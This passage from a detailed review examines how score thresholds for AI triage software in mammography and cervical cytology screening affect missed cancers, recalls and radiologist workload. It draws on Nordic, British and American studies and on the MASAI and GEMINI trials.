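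About half of the exams came from ordinary clinical practice, and doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or with ultrasound. These tumours may not have been visible on the mammogram, so the 7% was probably higher than it would be in screening.

### Ordinary screening exams

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) used a newer version of the same software on 99,489 screening exams from Stavanger and Bergen. The table lists the study's counts beside those of Hovda and colleagues, who ran Vara on about a million Norwegian exams.

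| Exams that nobody reads | Share of all exams | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan and colleagues: scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) | 44 of 195 (23%) |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 64 (33%) |
| Scores 1–8 | 79.4% | 42 (6.1%) | 84 (43%) |
| Scores 1–9 | 89.5% | 71 (10.3%) | 108 (55%) |
| Hovda and colleagues: lowest half | 50% | 21 of 5,977 (0.4%) | 342 of 1,812 (19%) |
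| Lowest 70% | 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34%) |
| Lowest 80% | 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46%) |
| Lowest 90% | 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (62%) |

At the threshold that lost 7% of cancers in 2019, the Norwegian filter loses 2.2% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. With interval cancers included, it loses 59 of 883, or 6.7%. Of those 59 women, 44 had interval cancers. Radiologists had read their mammograms without diagnosing cancer, so filtering out those exams would have changed little for them. The other 15 women would have received a normal result instead of a diagnosis.

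Missed cancers rise faster at higher thresholds. In the smaller cohort, extending the filter from score 5 to score 7 removes another 15,297 exams from human reading and misses 6 more screen-detected cancers. Adding score 8 removes only 8,510 more exams and misses another 21 cancers. In the larger study, going from 50% to 70% misses 86 more cancers among about 203,000 exams, while going from 80% to 90% misses 223 more among half as many exams.

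Vara has better results at similar shares, but the table isn't a fair comparison of the products because the exams came from different hospitals. All the exams in the smaller cohort were taken on GE machines, the make on which Vara also had its lowest AUC.

Leaving the lowest-scoring 70% unread would have lowered the whole programme's sensitivity in the larger study from 76.7% to 75.3%, counting interval cancers as misses. Some of the 107 cancers this would have missed were faint. In 40 cases, one radiologist had seen nothing and the other had noted a probably benign finding. But in 12 cases both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion, and Hovda and colleagues think the software should most likely have scored these higher. The invasive tumours among the 107 were somewhat smaller than those in the top 3% of scores (median 10 mm against 13 mm), but 18% of them had reached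 the lymph nodes, so they can't be assumed harmless.

Hovda and colleagues could identify the lowest-scoring 70% of exams because they had the full set of a million. A working programme has to decide on each exam as it arrives, so it needs a raw score cutoff fixed in advance, and the share of exams below that cutoff will change over time.

### Thresholds by breast density

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and radiologists miss more cancers in dense breasts. Bergan and colleagues nevertheless tested having people read fewer of those exams, because the software gave cancers in dense breasts particularly high scores. Of the screen-detected cancers in extremely dense breasts, 36 of 38 scored 10, compared with 68 of 81 in the fattiest breasts.

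Filtering out exams scoring 1 to 7 for all women removes 70.8% of exams and misses 21 screen-detected cancers. If people read only exams scoring 10 for women with extremely dense breasts, and 8 to 10 for everyone else, the filter removes 72.1% and misses 23. Applying the score-10 rule to the next density grade as well removes 77.0% and misses 33. Compared with filtering out scores 1 to 7 for all women, this last rule removes 6,172 more exams and misses 12 more cancers. That is slightly fewer additional missed cancers per additional exam removed than if score 8 were also filtered out for all women, but the difference rests on so few cancers that it could easily be chance.

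A third version applies the stricter rule to exams in the two highest breast-density grades and has people read everything else. It removes only 26.6% of exams from human reading and misses 17 cancers. Filtering out scores 1 to 5 for women of any breast density removes twice as many exams and misses 15 cancers.

None of these counts includes interval cancers, which is a serious gap. Women with extremely dense breasts had 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 exams, ten times the rate in the fattiest breasts. Of the 105 interval cancers in the two densest grades, 51 scored below 10. Radiologists had missed these cancers, but a rule that stops people from reading such exams removes any chance of catching them. The case for density-dependent thresholds therefore looks weak on these data.

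### Where the second reading does most good

Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, compared 11 ways of dividing the reading between software and radiologists, using 122,969 Norwegian exams. Two radiologists had read each exam independently, so the researchers could remove one or both readings and see which cancers would still have been found. Ten rows of the results show the pattern.

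| Who reads | Readings saved | Exams sent to consensus | Screen-detected cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read everything (actual practice) | 0% | 10,790 | 752 |
| 1–7: one person; 8–10: two | 35% | 8,880 | 746 |
| 1–5: nobody; 6–10: two | 50% | 7,955 | 735 |
| One person reads everything; AI flags the top 5.8% | 50% | 12,724 | 721 |
| One person reads everything; AI flags the top 10.1% | 50% | 17,394 | 729 |
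| 1–5: nobody; 6–7.5: one; above 7.5: two | 63% | 6,934 | 731 |
| 1–5: nobody; 6–7.5: two; above 7.5: one | 63% | 6,322 | 655 |
| 1–7: nobody; 8–10: two | 70% | 5,894 | 719 |
| 1–5: nobody; 6–10: one | 75% | 5,301 | 651 |
| 1–9: nobody; 10: two | 90% | 2,805 | 653 |

The two arrangements that save 63% use the same number of readings, but putting the second reader on the high scores instead of the middle ones finds 76 more cancers. In the last two rows, two people reading only the exams that score 10 find 653 cancers with 20 readings per 100 women, while one person reading every exam that scores 6 or higher finds 651 with 50. Almost a quarter of the screen-detected cancers in this sample were flagged by only one of the two radiologists, and most cancers score 10, so a second reader is worth having for those exams.

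Three arrangements save exactly half of the readings, but they send between 7,955 and 17,394 exams to a consensus meeting. Larsen and colleagues warn against treating reading volume as workload, both because these meetings add work and because high-scoring exams probably take longer to read. Their estimates are less certain where the software acts as a reader. In the row with 729 cancers, about 9% reached the meeting only because the software flagged them, and the count assumes that the meeting would have recalled all of those women.

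### Matching the software to a reader

When software replaces a human reader, researchers often choose a score threshold that matches the reader's sensitivity or specificity. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, did this with 257,671 mammograms from Southern Denmark. The region's first readers had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. The AI system, Transpara, needed a threshold of 9.57 on its ten-point scale to match that sensitivity and 9.71 to match the specificity.

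The small gap between the two thresholds affected both the number of cancers found and the workload. With the software as first reader at 9.57, the programme would have found 46 more cancers than ordinary double reading, but also made 1,708 more recalls (up 25%) and 5,831 more arbitrations (up 78%). At 9.71, it would have found 13 more cancers, with no real change in recalls and 2,841 more arbitrations (up 38%). Elhakim and colleagues conclude that only the higher threshold would reliably relieve the staff.

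Even those gains depend on a generous assumption about arbitration. When the software and the second reader disagreed and the records contained no arbitration decision, a simulated arbitrator decided, with the same accuracy as the real arbitrators. The real arbitrators had judged exams that at least one radiologist had found suspicious, whereas an arbitrator may well dismiss a flag raised only by the software.

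At a threshold of 9.57, the simulated programme lost 54 screen-detected cancers and gained 100 interval cancers. But in a Swedish review that Larsen and colleagues cite, only 58% of interval cancers with a score of 10 had both left some sign on the earlier mammogram and been marked in the right place by the software. If the same share held in Denmark, the gain at 9.57 would shrink to 58, barely more than the 54 lost. At 9.71, the same correction would leave a gain of about 46 against a loss of 66. The correction is rough, because the Swedish figure comes from an older version of the software and a lower threshold, but it is large enough to eliminate the benefit.

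*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested a different program on nearly the same exams and got different results. The program, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, scores exams from 0 to 100%. Matching the first reader's sensitivity gave a threshold of 79.75%, and matching the first reader's specificity gave 80.99%. At the 80.99% threshold, the software's performance on its own was statistically indistinguishable from a first reader's. The two rules give the same threshold if the software's ROC curve passes through the reader's own point. They give different thresholds when the software is worse or better than the reader, and an institution most needs to know which rule it is using in those cases.

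The threshold also depends on which readers it is set to match. In the same Danish data, second readers had a sensitivity of 67.8%, compared with 63.5% for first readers. People with less than five years' experience did most of the first readings. Test conditions matter even more. According to a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, 552 people read a test set that Lunit's program also scored. The program matched their average sensitivity at a threshold of 3.055, while its developer recommends 10.38. Both are far below the Danish threshold of 80. People who know they are taking a test full of cancers probably flag much more than they would at work, and a threshold set to match them will also flag more.

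Setting the threshold to match one reader's sensitivity also ignores the other reader's contribution. *Implications for downstream workload based on calibrating an artificial intelligence detection algorithm* (Dembrower, Salim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to set the threshold for software that replaces one of two radiologists. In its data, two radiologists together had a sensitivity of 78.6% and flagged 6.1% of exams. When the software alone matched one radiologist's sensitivity, the software and the remaining radiologist together reached 82.4% sensitivity but flagged 12.6% of exams. When the threshold was set so that this pair matched the sensitivity of two radiologists, the pair flagged 7.0%.

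The usual rule doubles the number of exams that need further review, while the pair rule adds about 15%. In 10,000 exams that include 80 cancers, the usual rule would flag roughly 560 more exams and catch 3 more cancers than the pair rule. Software and a human reader overlap less in the cancers they detect than two human readers do, so the software doesn't need to be as sensitive as the reader it replaces. Kühl and colleagues found that Lunit's program and the first reader disagreed on 23% of all cancers.

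A programme that wants to keep its present standard should therefore choose a threshold that matches the sensitivity of two radiologists together. The Danish threshold of 9.71 came close by accident, with a simulated sensitivity of 74.6% against 73.9% for the two radiologists.

### Fixing the workload first

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, instead set the workload reduction first. They used 249,402 Danish exams to compare three workflows, each of which had to cut human readings by about half. Lunit's program replaced the first reader in one workflow and the second reader in another, with the 80.99% threshold from the earlier study in both.

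In the third workflow, the software cleared exams below 3.36% and recalled women above 95.29% without human review. Two radiologists read the rest. The thresholds were set so that half of all exams fell in the middle group and the overall recall rate stayed the same.

| Workflow | Cancers found per 1,000 exams | Change in human readings | Change in arbitration rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
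| Ordinary double reading | 6.03 | – | – |
| AI replaces the first reader | 6.09 | −48.8% | +0.99 |
| AI replaces the second reader | 5.91 | −48.7% | +1.22 |
| AI clears or recalls half; two people read the rest | 6.14 | −49.7% | −0.88 |

Replacing the more experienced second reader instead of the first leads to about 45 more missed cancers in this sample, with the same software, threshold and workload saving. A workload target does not specify which reader to replace.

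The comparison was biased in favour of the triage workflow, which looked best on every measure. In that workflow, a very high score led directly to a recall, with no real or simulated arbitration. All three workflows found fewer of the screen-detected cancers than ordinary reading but more of the interval cancers. If a woman's cancer surfaced within two years, the simulation counted it as found, although doctors examining her at the time might have seen nothing. Elhakim and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same exams they used to test them, which tends to overstate the software's performance. They recommend replacing the first reader because Danish guidelines don't currently allow a programme to replace both.

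A programme can also keep its total workload the same and shift reading time to the highest-risk exams. Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2025), in *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence*, simulated this for tomosynthesis, which shows more cancers than ordinary mammography but takes about twice as long to read. They used data from 14,772 women in Malmö who had had both kinds of exam. In the simulation, software scored the tomosynthesis images, and two radiologists read the full set for the 30% of women with the highest scores. For the other women, one radiologist read a two-dimensional image generated from the same scan.

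If reading one flat image takes one unit of time, double reading of ordinary mammograms takes 29,544 units and found 95 cancers. The sorted workflow would take 28,128 units and find 122. Double reading of all the tomosynthesis images would find 127 but take 59,088 units. A higher threshold, which sends 22% of women to the full reading, would reduce the sorted workflow to 24,573 units and find 120 cancers, saving 3,555 units but missing two more cancers than the lower threshold. Recalls would rise by roughly 10% at the lower threshold and 6.5% at the higher one.

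Much of the gain from 95 to 122 cancers comes from better images rather than sorting. One radiologist reading every tomosynthesis exam would also take 29,544 units, and the published counts imply that this would have found between 105 and 116 cancers. Sorting therefore adds between 6 and 17, which is still a good gain for a threshold that adds no reading time. However, nobody in Malmö had read the generated flat images, so Dahlblom and colleagues used readings of ordinary mammograms in their place in the simulation.

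The researchers kept a person on every exam partly because surveys show that women expect it. An earlier study of the Malmö data, *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, used the software to remove low-risk exams from human reading and still found almost all the cancers detected by double reading of tomosynthesis.

### Gross and net misses

Cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway shouldn't be counted as misses caused by an AI filter. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates to make this distinction. The gross false omission rate is the share of filtered exams that belong to women with cancer. The net false omission rate counts only those cancers that radiologists had caught when they read every exam.

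One retrospective study applies two thresholds to 114,229 mammograms from San Francisco, scored by Mirai, an open-source program that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer. The Youden index picks the higher threshold.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams filtered out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers radiologists had also missed | 19 | 82 |
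| Cancers radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

(The preprint, *Triage with AI*, gives the net rate at the higher threshold as 0.017%, which is a misprint.)

Although the net rate is only 0.17%, the filter would lose 20% of the 716 cancers that radiologists had caught. At a threshold that removes about 70% of exams, it would lose 17%, while the Norwegian filters that removed a similar share lost 2% or 3%. Mirai is designed to estimate risk rather than detect tumours, and it used only two-dimensional images, whereas the radiologists sometimes had tomosynthesis too. Bernstein and colleagues stress that they recommend neither the program nor the thresholds. Still, anyone quoting a false omission rate should also give the share of caught cancers that the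 filter would lose.

The study then adjusts for how radiologists might use the time they save. At a threshold of 0.05, radiologists would still read the exams of 129 women whose cancers they had originally missed. If having fewer exams to read, with cancer in a larger share of them, helped radiologists catch 30% of these cancers, they would find about 39 more and lose 30 in the skipped exams. The programme could then skip human reading for 36% of exams and still find slightly more cancers overall.

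The 30% is a guess, as they say themselves, and the answer depends heavily on it. If radiologists caught 10% of the cancers they used to miss, the programme could filter out only 21% of exams without a net loss. At 50% it could filter out 46%, and at 70% it could filter out 53%. If their performance didn't improve at all, even the smallest filter in the published table would lose a cancer or two. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators might require a threshold with no net loss, but somebody would first have to measure how much radiologists improve. (For a live project that speeds up follow-up for high-risk women, researchers used the same mammograms more simply. They flagged the top 10%, based on what the clinic could handle, according to *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*.)

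The net count is easier in French screening, because a second radiologist reads only the exams that the first has called negative, so any cancer found there is one that the first reading missed. Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* describes a 2026 study by Mesurolle and colleagues that covered 55,589 such exams. According to the MedPath registration, the aim was to remove exams with almost no chance of cancer from the second reading.

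The software, MammoScreen, rated 76.6% of the exams as low risk. An additional 183 recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, only one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes these recalls to the software, but they were probably the second readers' own, because the software was scoring old exams and could not have led to recalls. The second reading therefore found one cancer in about 42,600 low-risk exams and 11 in the other 13,000. This is a strong argument for dropping most second readings, but with only one cancer in the low-risk group, the true rate there could easily be several times higher.

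### Readers who change, and cancers nobody found

Nearly all these simulations assume that radiologists would have made the same decisions with the software in place. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues state this assumption and doubt it. In the cohort from Stavanger and Bergen, filtering out scores 1 to 7 would raise the rate of screen-detected cancers among the remaining exams from 7 to 23 per 1,000. People find things more easily when they are less rare, so sensitivity and needless recalls might both rise. Radiologists may also look less carefully at an exam if they know the software gave it a low score. Retrospective studies can't measure the size of either effect.

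Retrospective studies can even get the direction of a change in cancer detection wrong. Larsen and colleagues simulated giving low-scoring exams one reader instead of two by deleting readings from a fixed set, so the number of cancers detected could only fall. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists supported by the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

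The recorded outcomes are also biased, because a radiologist's suspicion led to a recall and perhaps a biopsy that could confirm a cancer, whereas nobody acted on the software's flags, which came years later. A study counts a flag as a false alarm if the tumour was real but no doctor found it during follow-up, and as a success if the breast was healthy at the time but developed a tumour a year later. Longer follow-up catches more of the hidden tumours but also includes more new ones. The San Francisco study stopped at 12 months and counted 17% of its cancers as missed by radiologists, while the Danish studies followed women for up to 24 months and classed 27% as interval cancers.

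When Elhakim and colleagues also counted cancers from the next screening round and from up to seven years after the exam, the software's sensitivity was higher than the first reader's at both thresholds. The software may have detected tumours that people overlooked, or flagged breasts in which cancer was likely to develop later. To find out which, doctors would have to call back women whom the software flagged and both radiologists cleared, and examine them straight away.

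## Prospective trials of triage with a threshold set in advance

A prospective study sets the threshold first and then applies it to new cases, so its results include any changes in how people work once they have the software. Cervical screening had such studies long before breast screening did. In cervical screening, technicians called cytoscreeners search microscope slides for abnormal cells. More than nine in ten slides have none, so laboratories had reason to want a machine that could clear some of them.

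### Slides that nobody reads

The FDA first approved AutoPap, a machine from the American company NeoPath, as a safety check. People read every slide, and the machine then rescanned the ones they had passed as normal. NeoPath wanted the machine to go first, so that no person would read some of the slides. According to Citeline's *In Brief*, an advisory panel rejected this in September 1996, and the company then submitted results from about 31,500 slides. The FDA approved the change in May 1998.

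FDA's approval notice, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), allows AutoPap to clear up to 25% of the slides it processes without further review and requires it to select at least 15% for a second human reading. Even a laboratory that clears the full 25% therefore needs at least 90 human readings for every 100 slides. Laboratories may not use the machine on slides they consider high-risk. Neither percentage limits the number of abnormal slides that are cleared without human review.

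Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that, in the clinical study behind the approval, screening with AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and false positives than ordinary practice. Because that result covers the whole process, it doesn't show how safe the filter was on its own. The second readings may have caught more abnormal slides than the filter missed.

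A British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), did measure the filter separately, using 72,837 samples from Greater Manchester. Cytoscreeners read 24,566 samples only manually. They read the other 48,271 both manually and with one of two automated systems, and the worse result determined the woman's care. One system was FocalPoint, the later name of AutoPap.

FocalPoint marked 22% of its slides as needing no further review. People read those slides anyway, so the researchers could tell that they contained 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+ (precancerous changes serious enough to treat, or cancer). The trial also included some samples from women already attending hospital clinics with abnormal results. Kitchener and colleagues estimate that the filter would have missed less than 1% of cases if it had covered only routine screening samples. This supports the American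 rule against using the machine on high-risk slides.

Kitchener and colleagues nevertheless advised against automation-assisted reading, for reasons that had little to do with the filter. The trial mainly tested a different function, in which the machine picks out the most suspicious parts of a slide and the cytoscreener looks at those instead of the whole slide. Cytoscreeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with this method, but sensitivity for CIN2+ was 8% lower than with ordinary reading. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown people the abnormal cells and they had failed to recognise them, so a more sensitive threshold for picking out areas would not have helped much.

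Reading was faster with the machines, but each case of CIN2+ cost slightly more to find (£2,892, compared with £2,838 without them) when the companies' prices for equipment were included. The cytoscreeners also found assisted reading more monotonous.

The filter saved money. Reading every slide by hand instead would be worthwhile only for a health service willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case found. A service that already pays an average of £2,838 per case might well accept that price, but the calculation includes samples from high-risk women. With routine samples alone, there would be fewer missed cases to find, and each would cost more. Kitchener and colleagues thought the filter deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time.

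FocalPoint stayed in production for some years, and FDA's *P950009 S020* approved a manufacturing site for it in 2016. The FDA lists the approval of PAPNET, a competing system for rechecking slides, as withdrawn in 2009. Newer products put more emphasis on helping a human reader. The FDA describes Hologic's Genius system, for example, as using AI to assist in the review of digital slide images. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* reports a 2026 modelling study in which such assistance cut laboratory staff time in England by almost 70%, with experts still making the final decisions. A model of staff time can't test whether people recognise what the software shows them, which is the obvious thing to check after MAVARIC.

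### One reader up to 9, two readers at 10

MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara 1.7.

In the trial that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, one radiologist read each exam that scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam that scored 10 or had no score. Radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they could also display the software's marks on suspicious areas, but only after looking at the images without them. The 1% of exams with the highest scores had an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless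 the finding was an obvious false alarm.

An interim report, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, gives the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. (The table leaves out 306 exams without a score.)

| AI score | Radiologists per exam | Exams | Cancers found | Exams per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
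| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The published reasons for choosing 10 are brief. The trial's registration, Region Skåne's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), called for double reading for about 10% of women. Lång and colleagues add that cancer becomes much more common at a score of 10. Earlier studies of the same software version had found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers and 45% of interval cancers in that band. In the trial, the band contained 85% of screen-detected cancers. Neither source compares 10 with a lower threshold or puts a value on a missed cancer.

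The trade-off for the whole trial is more explicit in the registration. Considering the effect on workload, the trial would count as a success if interval cancers were at most 20% more common in the AI group. At the rate later seen under double reading, this limit would allow about 19 additional interval cancers among the 53,043 women.

### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final outcome, two years after the last women were screened. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the other counts come from Hernström and colleagues.

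| | AI group | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

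Human readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell by 44%. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the interim data that it was 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 exams an hour.

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its criterion. The data are also compatible with a small increase, so the trial did not establish that AI support lowers the rate of interval cancers.

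The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including the harmless ones. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76 too. Chance could account for some of that gap but not most of it. So many of the extra cancers would probably have been diagnosed later, perhaps at the next screen, or never have caused any trouble.

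The types of tumour are fairly reassuring on this point. Compared with double reading, the AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of up to 20 mm, but no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Finding tumours early should eventually mean fewer advanced ones. The cancers found in this screening round show no clear sign of that, with 73 at stage 2 or above in the AI group and 76 under double reading. Among interval cancers, however, 38 were larger than 20 mm in the AI group and 48 under double reading. The team plans to study results from the next screening round, which should show more.

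The AI group's lead in cancer detection may have grown during the trial, even though the threshold stayed the same. The AI group had 20% more screen-detected cancers than the control group in the interim report and 29% more by the end. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones gives detection rates for the last quarter of the women of roughly 7.2 per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.6 per 1,000 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. That is plausible, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the increase.

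### Which part of the procedure did the work?

MASAI changed several things at once. Most exams had one reader instead of two, but radiologists also saw AI scores and marks, and were instructed to recall most women with the highest scores. Single reading is unlikely to reveal more cancers than double reading, so the gain in detection probably came from the other changes, which outweighed any loss from single reading. The trial can't show how large that loss was.

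Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence radiologists. They expected that knowing an exam's score would help radiologists recall fewer healthy women when it was low and overlook fewer cancers when it was high. The radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 39% of the women with the extra flag despite the instruction. The result may therefore depend on having experienced readers, as 14 of the 16 radiologists had read screening exams for more than five years.

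A third group, with scores and marks but two readers for every exam, would have isolated the effect of the threshold, but the trial had no such group. Lång describes a partial substitute in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The team is running the software on the control group's exams to compare how radiologists did at each level of risk with and without its help. This may show whether the scores and marks together changed radiologists' decisions, but it can't easily separate their effects.

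As a rough estimate from the interim counts, a threshold of 8 would have sent another 6,351 exams to a second reader, lowering the saving in readings from 44% to about 37%. In the Norwegian data of Larsen and colleagues, almost a quarter of screen-detected cancers had been flagged by only one of two radiologists. If the two are equally good, a second reader adds about one cancer for every eight that the first finds. The single readers in MASAI found 30 cancers among exams scoring 8 or 9, so a second reader might have found about four more, or one for every 1,600 or so extra readings.

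For exams scoring 1 to 7, the same estimate gives less than one additional cancer for 30,464 more readings. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two. Cancers with lower scores may be fainter, which would make a second reader more useful, but second readers in this part of Sweden can see the first reader's verdict, which may make them less likely to disagree. Even so, the estimate suggests that most of the benefit of a lower threshold would come from scores 8 and 9.

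Pooled results also give little help in choosing a threshold. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* combines several triage studies and reports that triage detected almost the same number of cancers as ordinary reading (a ratio of 1.02), with hardly any variation between studies. But in each study, researchers had set the threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. The agreement between studies shows that researchers can meet that target, but it provides little evidence about what happens at other thresholds.

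### Copying the number 10

Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. A region that adopts the rule "two readers at 10" may not get the threshold that MASAI tested. Only 7.2% of the trial's exams scored 10, rather than the planned 10%, so double reading covered fewer women than intended. At 10%, the reduction in readings would have been about 43%, so the shortfall made little difference to the trial's workload. A larger difference in another region could matter more.

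For the extra flag, the researchers instead looked at the scores in their own screening population and chose a raw score of 9.8 to pick out the top 1%. In the trial it picked out 1.2%.

Software updates can also change the meaning of a 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, on the same Norwegian exams, 87.1% of screen-detected cancers scored 10 with version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, and 93.5% with version 2.1. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 stayed at about 45%. A programme using the newer version would therefore give a second reading to more of the cancers that radiologists can find, an improvement that the trial didn't measure. Lång and colleagues are keeping the trial's mammograms so that researchers can rerun them with later versions.

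### Seventeen workflows on the same women

The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested several thresholds on the same 10,889 women, who attended screening in the Aberdeen area in 2023. The software, Mia, comes with six thresholds set by its vendor, Kheiron. The study used four, numbered from 1 (fewest exams flagged) to 4 (most exams flagged). Before collecting data, the researchers specified 17 workflows that used these thresholds in different ways.

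The only workflow that ran live was the further review, at threshold 2, of exams that the software had flagged and ordinary double reading had cleared. It led to the detection of the 11 additional cancers. The first and second readers could not see the software's output, but the senior readers who did the review saw its marks. They recalled 55 women, a follow-up that the retrospective studies lacked.

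The researchers simulated the workload savings by removing second readings from the records. In one version, the software replaces the second reader whenever its result matches the first reader's, whether normal or recall. In a more cautious version, it replaces the second reader only when the first reader and the software both classify the exam as normal, so no woman is recalled based on only one reader and the software. The primary workflow combines the cautious version with the live review. The table shows changes relative to ordinary double reading.

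| Workflow | Vendor threshold | Human readings | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 1 | −44% | −5.8% | 1 fewer |
| Software replaces the second reader only if both say normal | 3 | −37% | −12.2% | No change |
| Primary workflow: the row above plus the live review | 3, then 2 for the review | −31% | −0.8% | 11 more |
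| Live review added to double reading | 2 | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more |
| The same review, simulated | 1 | +4% | +9.3% | 10 more |

The workflow with a 44% saving missed one more cancer in this sample than the workflow with a 37% saving. The two differ in both their rules and their thresholds, so the table doesn't show which difference caused the extra miss. Double reading had found only 106 cancers in total, so differences of one or two between workflows could be chance. Even the workflow that missed none of the 106 could have a true miss rate of nearly 3% relative to double reading.

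The 31% saving for the primary workflow assumes that one person does each additional review. In the study, two or three people did. With two the saving would be 25%, and with three it would be 19%. The software also couldn't read about a tenth of the exams sent to it, because they fell outside its intended use, and those women would still need two readers. Spread over all the exams, a 31% saving becomes about 28%. (An IT fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the software at all.)

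Counting readings overstates how much work the additional reviews took. Timed with a stopwatch, 63% of them took less than 30 seconds, while an ordinary first or second reading at this centre takes 30 to 60 seconds. Reviewers could often dismiss a flag by checking that the area looked the same on the woman's previous mammogram. Software that made this comparison might avoid many of those flags without a higher threshold.

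Nobody knows how the readers would have behaved under the simulated workflows. First readers knew that a second person would look at every exam, and they might read differently if they were often the only reader. The study also has no results on interval cancers yet. Those results will take longer than they did in Sweden because women in Britain attend screening every three years.

The researchers set the thresholds using older exams from the same site, because time and governance constraints ruled out the recalibration Kheiron had recommended before the study. Changes to the site's mammography machines had already disrupted the software's results once. At threshold 2, the software flagged 14.6% of exams, compared with 13.0% in the older data, or roughly 170 extra flags among the 10,889 women. The researchers couldn't tell whether ordinary variation or a change in the machines' software before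 the study caused the increase. To avoid further shifts, the centre postponed all changes to its machines until the study was over, which a service in permanent use could not do for long.

### Routine use in Denmark and Germany

The Capital Region of Denmark already uses AI in routine screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites Danish results in which detection rose by 1 cancer per 1,000 women, recalls fell by 20.5% and reading workload fell by 33.5%. If the whole saving came from giving low-scoring exams one reader instead of two, about two thirds of exams had a single reader. In MASAI, 92% did, so the Danish threshold would have been considerably lower than 10. The workload figure is also an average, so it would not show whether the threshold changed during the period.

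A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives results from a study that is very likely the Danish one. Detection rose by 17%, reading workload fell by 34% and false positives fell by 32%. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose by 48%. Combined with the rise in detection, this implies that recalls fell by about 21%, almost exactly the Danish figure. The study was not randomised, so some of the improvement may reflect differences between the groups of women or other changes in the service. A threshold that sends most women's scans to a single reader could by itself reduce recalls, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in detection, for the same reason as in MASAI.

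The position paper also lists a study that found 18% more cancers, with a 20% higher share of cancers among recalled women. These figures are probably from PRAIM, a study of AI-supported reading in the German screening programme. They imply that the number of recalls hardly changed. This is encouraging for using AI in ordinary practice, but choosing a threshold also requires the number of exams on either side of it and the number of cancers missed below it.

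## Local validation: moving a threshold to a new site or machine

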